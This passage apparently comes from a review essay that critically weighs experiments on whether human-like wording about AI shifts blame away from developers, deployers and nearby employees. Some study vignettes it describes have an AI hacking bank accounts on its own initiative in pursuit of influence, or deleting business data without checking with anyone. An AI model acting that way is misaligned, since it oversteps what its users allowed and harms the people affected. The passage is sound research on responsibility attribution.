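The anthropomorphic wording may also have failed to make participants see the AI as more human, which is the first step in the critics' argument. Participants described a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and the researchers counted how often they used anthropomorphic language. For language models, there was strong evidence that the wording of the packet made no difference to this count. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that 954 people were no more likely overall to trust products with anthropomorphic descriptions. If the wording barely changes how people see the AI, its effect on blame is weak evidence of how people assign blame when they do see a mind in it.

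### Describing the harm and naming the company

The experiments differ in whether the description covers the harmful act itself and whether it mentions the company. Both differences matter for a phrase such as "the AI rejected the application", which describes the act and leaves out the company.

| Experiment | Did the varied wording describe the harmful event? | How did the developer or company appear? |
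|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, Study 2 | Yes, but the artist also did less in the agent story | An individual developer in both stories, no company |
| Petersen and Almor | Yes | Company named in both stories, with a larger role in the tool version |
| Hou and colleagues | No, only AI in general | "Developer or deployer" among the options in every ranking |

The two experiments that changed the description of the event found some shift in responsibility, and the one that changed only background reading found none. We would expect this if people infer responsibility from who did what in a particular case. But it is weak evidence that wording has an effect, because the descriptions of the event also changed the facts or the company's role.

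None of the three compared a story that names the company with one that omits it. Even if they had, asking "How responsible is the company?" would have reminded readers of the company, and people reading a news report get no such reminder. An experimenter could get closer to that situation by first asking readers to write in their own words who was to blame.

In *Mindful Explanations* (2023), Hindennach, Shi and colleagues tested what happens when readers think about the people behind a system. Their 199 participants read about an AI that had caused harm. Some also read an explanation of the system that used mental language, others read one without it, and the rest got no explanation. Mental language made participants more likely to think the AI was aware of the harm.

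After participants considered the part played by the experts who built the system, those who had read the plain explanation or none held the AI less responsible than before, while those who had read the mental explanation held it just as responsible. Hindennach and colleagues call this a "responsibility-concealing effect", but the name overstates the result, because people who still hold the AI responsible may hold the experts fully responsible too. The result does suggest that naming the company, as Brookings recommends, may not be enough to stop people blaming the AI if the same text describes it as thinking or deciding.

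## Whether humans lose the blame that the AI gains

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies on whether people who blame an AI more also blame the humans behind it less. In the two studies where participants divided a fixed amount of blame, the company received less when the AI received more. In the third, where participants rated the blame for each separately, it did not.

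### A persona and two ways of asking

Joo took the stories from real incidents. In 2020, for example, only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford's medical centre were included in the first distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, although some administrators and remote workers were. The centre's leaders apologised and said a complex algorithm had caused the mistake. In other stories, one AI showed violent videos to children and another labelled photos of African Americans as gorillas.

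In Study 1, 180 people each read three of five such stories and rated how much of a mind the AI had. They then divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, the AI's share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's almost 3 points lower. The programmer's and the government's shares were not significantly lower. Joo did not vary the description of the AI here, so the result shows only that people who see more mind in an AI also divide responsibility differently.

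Study 2 did vary it, with 163 participants. In one version of the vaccine story, an AI called Tay "determined the order" in which medical workers got the vaccine. The story described Tay as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. In the other version, an unnamed program "was used to determine the order". Because the human-like persona came with wording that presented the AI as the one acting, either could have affected the answers. Participants rated the AI with the persona as having more of a mind (3.03 against 2.31 on the seven-point scale). They also blamed it more, by about 0.7 points on a separate seven-point scale (p = .02). They did not blame the company, the programmers or the government significantly less, and if anything they blamed them slightly more.

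Study 3, with 101 participants, again measured blame as shares. In the story participants read, an AI at a video company called Videy let a three-year-old girl watch a gory cartoon. The story also described what the company, a programmer and an AI management team had each done. Some participants read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and was a fun-loving guy who played the guitar. This description raised the AI's share of the blame by 0.35 standard deviations (p = .04) and lowered the company's by 0.34 (p = .045).

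Those p-values come from one-tailed tests, which test for a difference in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would give about .09 for both, above the usual .05 threshold. Joo also predicted that some human party would lose blame, without specifying which one, and tested them all, so one barely significant fall is weak evidence.

Even if the fall is real, participants may not have viewed Videy more leniently. They were dividing a fixed total, so more blame for one party left less for the others. Study 2 is a better test of leniency because participants rated each party separately. The company's rating did not fall in that study, although a sample of that size could have missed a small effect. Joo suggests that separate ratings may have made it harder for participants to tell the parties' roles apart, but the fixed total can explain the difference between the studies without that. The studies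 also used different stories and personas, so a cleaner test would give everyone the same story and randomly assign them to divide a total or to rate each party.

Joo notes that Dong and Bocian had found a similar mismatch between the two kinds of measure, and advises caution. But Joo still concludes that perceiving a mind in an AI "diminishes accountability" for the company, and Carro and Lagnado later repeated the claim without mentioning how Joo measured blame.

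### A correlation of −0.68

Mello and colleagues make the bolder claim in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility* (2026) that they found "strong evidence for responsibility displacement". In their Study 2, 430 people read six descriptions of an AI home assistant that did a range of good and bad things. The assistant was highly anthropomorphic, slightly so or not at all. Anthropomorphism increased the blame on the AI. The evidence they cite for displacement is that participants who held the AI more responsible held the company that created it less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68.

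How strong it is depends on whether participants had to divide a fixed total. If they did, some negative correlation was certain in advance. Suppose that k parties share 100 percent and that each party's share varies equally from one participant to the next. Then

average correlation between two parties' shares = −1 / (k − 1)

When participants divide a fixed total of blame and each party's share varies equally, the average correlation between shares is −1 for two parties, −0.5 for three and −0.33 for four. If the AI and the company take most of the blame and the other parties' shares hardly vary, the correlation between those two moves towards −1, so −0.68 would be unremarkable. If participants rated each party separately, −0.68 would be striking, because some people give high ratings to everyone, which pushes the correlation up.

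Even then, the correlation is based on differences between people. Some people regard any AI as a mere product and blame only its maker, like many of those who refused to blame the robot in Malle and colleagues' mine experiments. A sample that includes such people would show a negative correlation even if the description of the assistant changed nobody's view of the company. To show that anthropomorphism shifts blame, a study would have to find that people who read the more human-like description blamed the company less. Mello and colleagues' summary of their results reports the description's effect on blame for the AI, but only the correlation for the company.

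### When the AI does more on its own

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that people blame the machine less whenever they blame developers more, as they would if blame were a fixed quantity. Across three studies, developers and users both got a lot of blame. Blame for developers depended largely on how fair participants thought an algorithm's decision was, and blame for users more on how harmful they thought it was. Perceived fairness and harm had little effect on blame for the machine, which depended on whether people saw AI systems as the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

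Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) did find a trade-off in *Who's to Blame*. Their three studies (628 participants in total) used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine independently contributed to a harm. In the first two studies, participants blamed a party more if it had broken a norm, and this difference was the same for humans and machines. In the third, blame for one party reduced blame for the other, whether that party was human or machine.

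So a machine may take blame off a person, but no more than another person would. Blame in these stories depended on how each party had behaved, which is very different from changing the verb used to describe an AI. The human was also acting alongside the machine, and people may judge the company that built it differently from someone who works with it.

People also don't always hold humans and AI to the same standard. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people judged accidents where a human and an intelligent car shared the driving and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the human more. Perhaps people see the human as being in charge when both control the car.

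*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied how much the AI did on its own and asked for separate ratings from 0 to 100. In the stories, an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user. In one version, the user tells it to hack the bank. In another, he only asks it to "generate money quickly" and the AI chooses the method. In a third, the AI also chooses the goal, because it has inferred that money would bring influence. Later studies added a developer, or described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and an "agentic tool" that carries out the plan.

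| Average blame, 0 to 100 | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not in story |
| AI chooses both goal and method | 49 | 73 | not in story |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, developer had skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User asks for money, AI described as two components | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (agentic tool) | not in story |

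The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the crime, even though participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame between the two. But a user who asks for money is less guilty than one who orders a hack, so participants had good reason to blame him less whatever they thought of the AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well barely changed either score.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Henry decided to hack the bank. He got 94 points of blame, 20 more than the AI had got for the same decision. People therefore still readily blame a human in the story, even when the AI starts the chain of events.

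The developer's scores are the most relevant to the critics' claim. When the AI chose the hack instead of following an order, its blame rose by 19 points, while the developer's went from 78 to 82, which was not a significant change. The story used strongly agentive language, saying that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", but participants still blamed the developer more than the AI (p = .004). This fits earlier research that Joo cites, in which people who saw a vehicle as more autonomous put more blame on parties such as its manufacturer.

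The comparison is confounded because the developer ignored test results in one story and skipped the tests in the other. The second story also said that, according to experts, proper testing could have anticipated the failure, so readers did not have to infer that the developer could have prevented the harm.

Adding the developer lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36 (p = .044), even though the user in this version had also gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's score fell by only 5 points, which was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that bringing in another human affects only how people judge the humans. Their data don't establish that the effect is limited to the humans, because the difference between the two drops was not significant either. They also recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

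In the version with two components, the user's blame fell further, from 50 to 28 (p < .001), although his request and the AI's actions were the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many parties they are shown, even when nobody tells them to divide it. If so, separate ratings are less independent than they look. The result also complicates the critics' remedy, because "language model" and "agentic tool" sound less human than an AI that acts as one agent, yet the user received less blame.

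### The employee beside the machine

The people nearest to an AI system may instead be blamed more because of it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. In each study, participants consider a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. One member is always human, and the other is either a human colleague or an AI system. The team makes a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and an internal audit holds the team responsible, but the story doesn't indicate which member was at fault.

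Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two team members. They gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person. In Study 2, 602 people read about an employee who worked with either "Employee 2" or an AI. When the team had only misnumbered files, participants gave the employee 54 points with a human teammate and 65 with the AI. The difference also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, which is surprising because people readily excuse their own mistakes. In Study 1, however, participants who imagined working with the AI took only 48 points themselves and gave the AI slightly more than half.

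This seems to contradict Longin and colleagues, whose participants held a driver less responsible when an AI assistant was active, but the two studies make different comparisons. The driver had either an AI assistant or no help, while the bank employee has either an AI or a colleague. A person who works with an AI could well get less blame than one who works alone and more than one who works with another person.

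Nyilasy and colleagues also tested why participants hold the human more responsible. In Study 2, participants thought the human had more autonomy, or freedom to choose what to do, than the AI, and this statistically accounted for about 44 percent of the effect. In Study 4, the 601 participants saw much less mind in the AI than in a human teammate, but how much mind they saw did not significantly predict how they divided responsibility. If this is right, a phrase like "the AI decided" matters less because it suggests that the system thinks than because it suggests that nobody was directing it. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers measured perceived autonomy rather than varying it. It is also limited because participants rated autonomy and responsibility on the same kind of slider.

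Participants couldn't use the slider to blame the bank's managers or the firm that supplied the AI. The results fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which a nearby employee takes the blame, but they can't show whether the organisation avoids it.

### When jurors cannot blame the AI

Nguyen and colleagues had 199 mock jurors divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and then took away the option to blame the AI. Each juror judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

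Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both their cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. This was most common in the two cases where the deployer had helped cause the harm. The AI got some fault in 40 percent of answers about the manuscript and 37 percent about the lost data, compared with 16 percent for the kidnapping and 10 percent for the diet. So the lack of a deployer at fault does not explain why jurors blamed the AI, though the cases differed in other ways too. A few jurors did reason as the critics fear. One gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and gave the deployer no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

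Jurors who saw more mind in AI were hardly more likely to give it a larger share of the blame. The rank correlation was 0.12 for perceived planning and self-control and 0.11 for perceived pleasure and pain, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the confidence intervals exclude anything above 0.3. This is only mild evidence against the idea that perceived mind drives blame, because the questions were about AI systems the jurors used in daily life, not the one in the case.

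Next, the researchers told jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. When some of the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer, Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage. They measure it against two benchmarks. Under the absolute one, the deployer takes over the AI's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee. Under the proportional one, the three remaining parties keep the same ratios to one another:

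new share = old share × 100 / (100 − AI's share)

Three jurors happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript identically at first, and then did three different things.

| Percent of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Absolute benchmark | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional benchmark | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
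| Juror P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

P167 gave all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer. P099 left the deployer 8 points short of the absolute benchmark, with 2 going to the victim and 6 to the user, but only scaled up the first answer and kept each party's blame relative to the others the same. P033 changed the relative blame. The deployer ended up 25 points below the absolute benchmark and 17 below the proportional one, with 10 points fewer than when the AI shared the fault, while the victim's share more than doubled.

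In 71 (73 percent) of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, the deployer did not take on the AI's full share. The rest went to the user alone in 31 of these answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. The figure matters for compensation because a victim with a larger share of the fault may recover less. But it is misleading as evidence of leniency towards deployers, because it counts jurors like P099. The deployer fell short of the proportional benchmark in 26 (27 percent) of the 95 answers for which that benchmark was defined.

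Those 26 answers suggest that telling people an AI can't be at fault does not reliably lead them to blame the company. They can't show that human-like language had drawn blame away from the company, because Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording.

This step also had no control group, and people rarely give the same numbers twice. The researchers allowed for a deviation of one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger. If a juror had given the AI 15 percent, a deployer's share 2 points below the benchmark would count as a shortfall. A control group that divided the fault twice, with the AI on the list both times, would show how many jurors' answers vary that much anyway.
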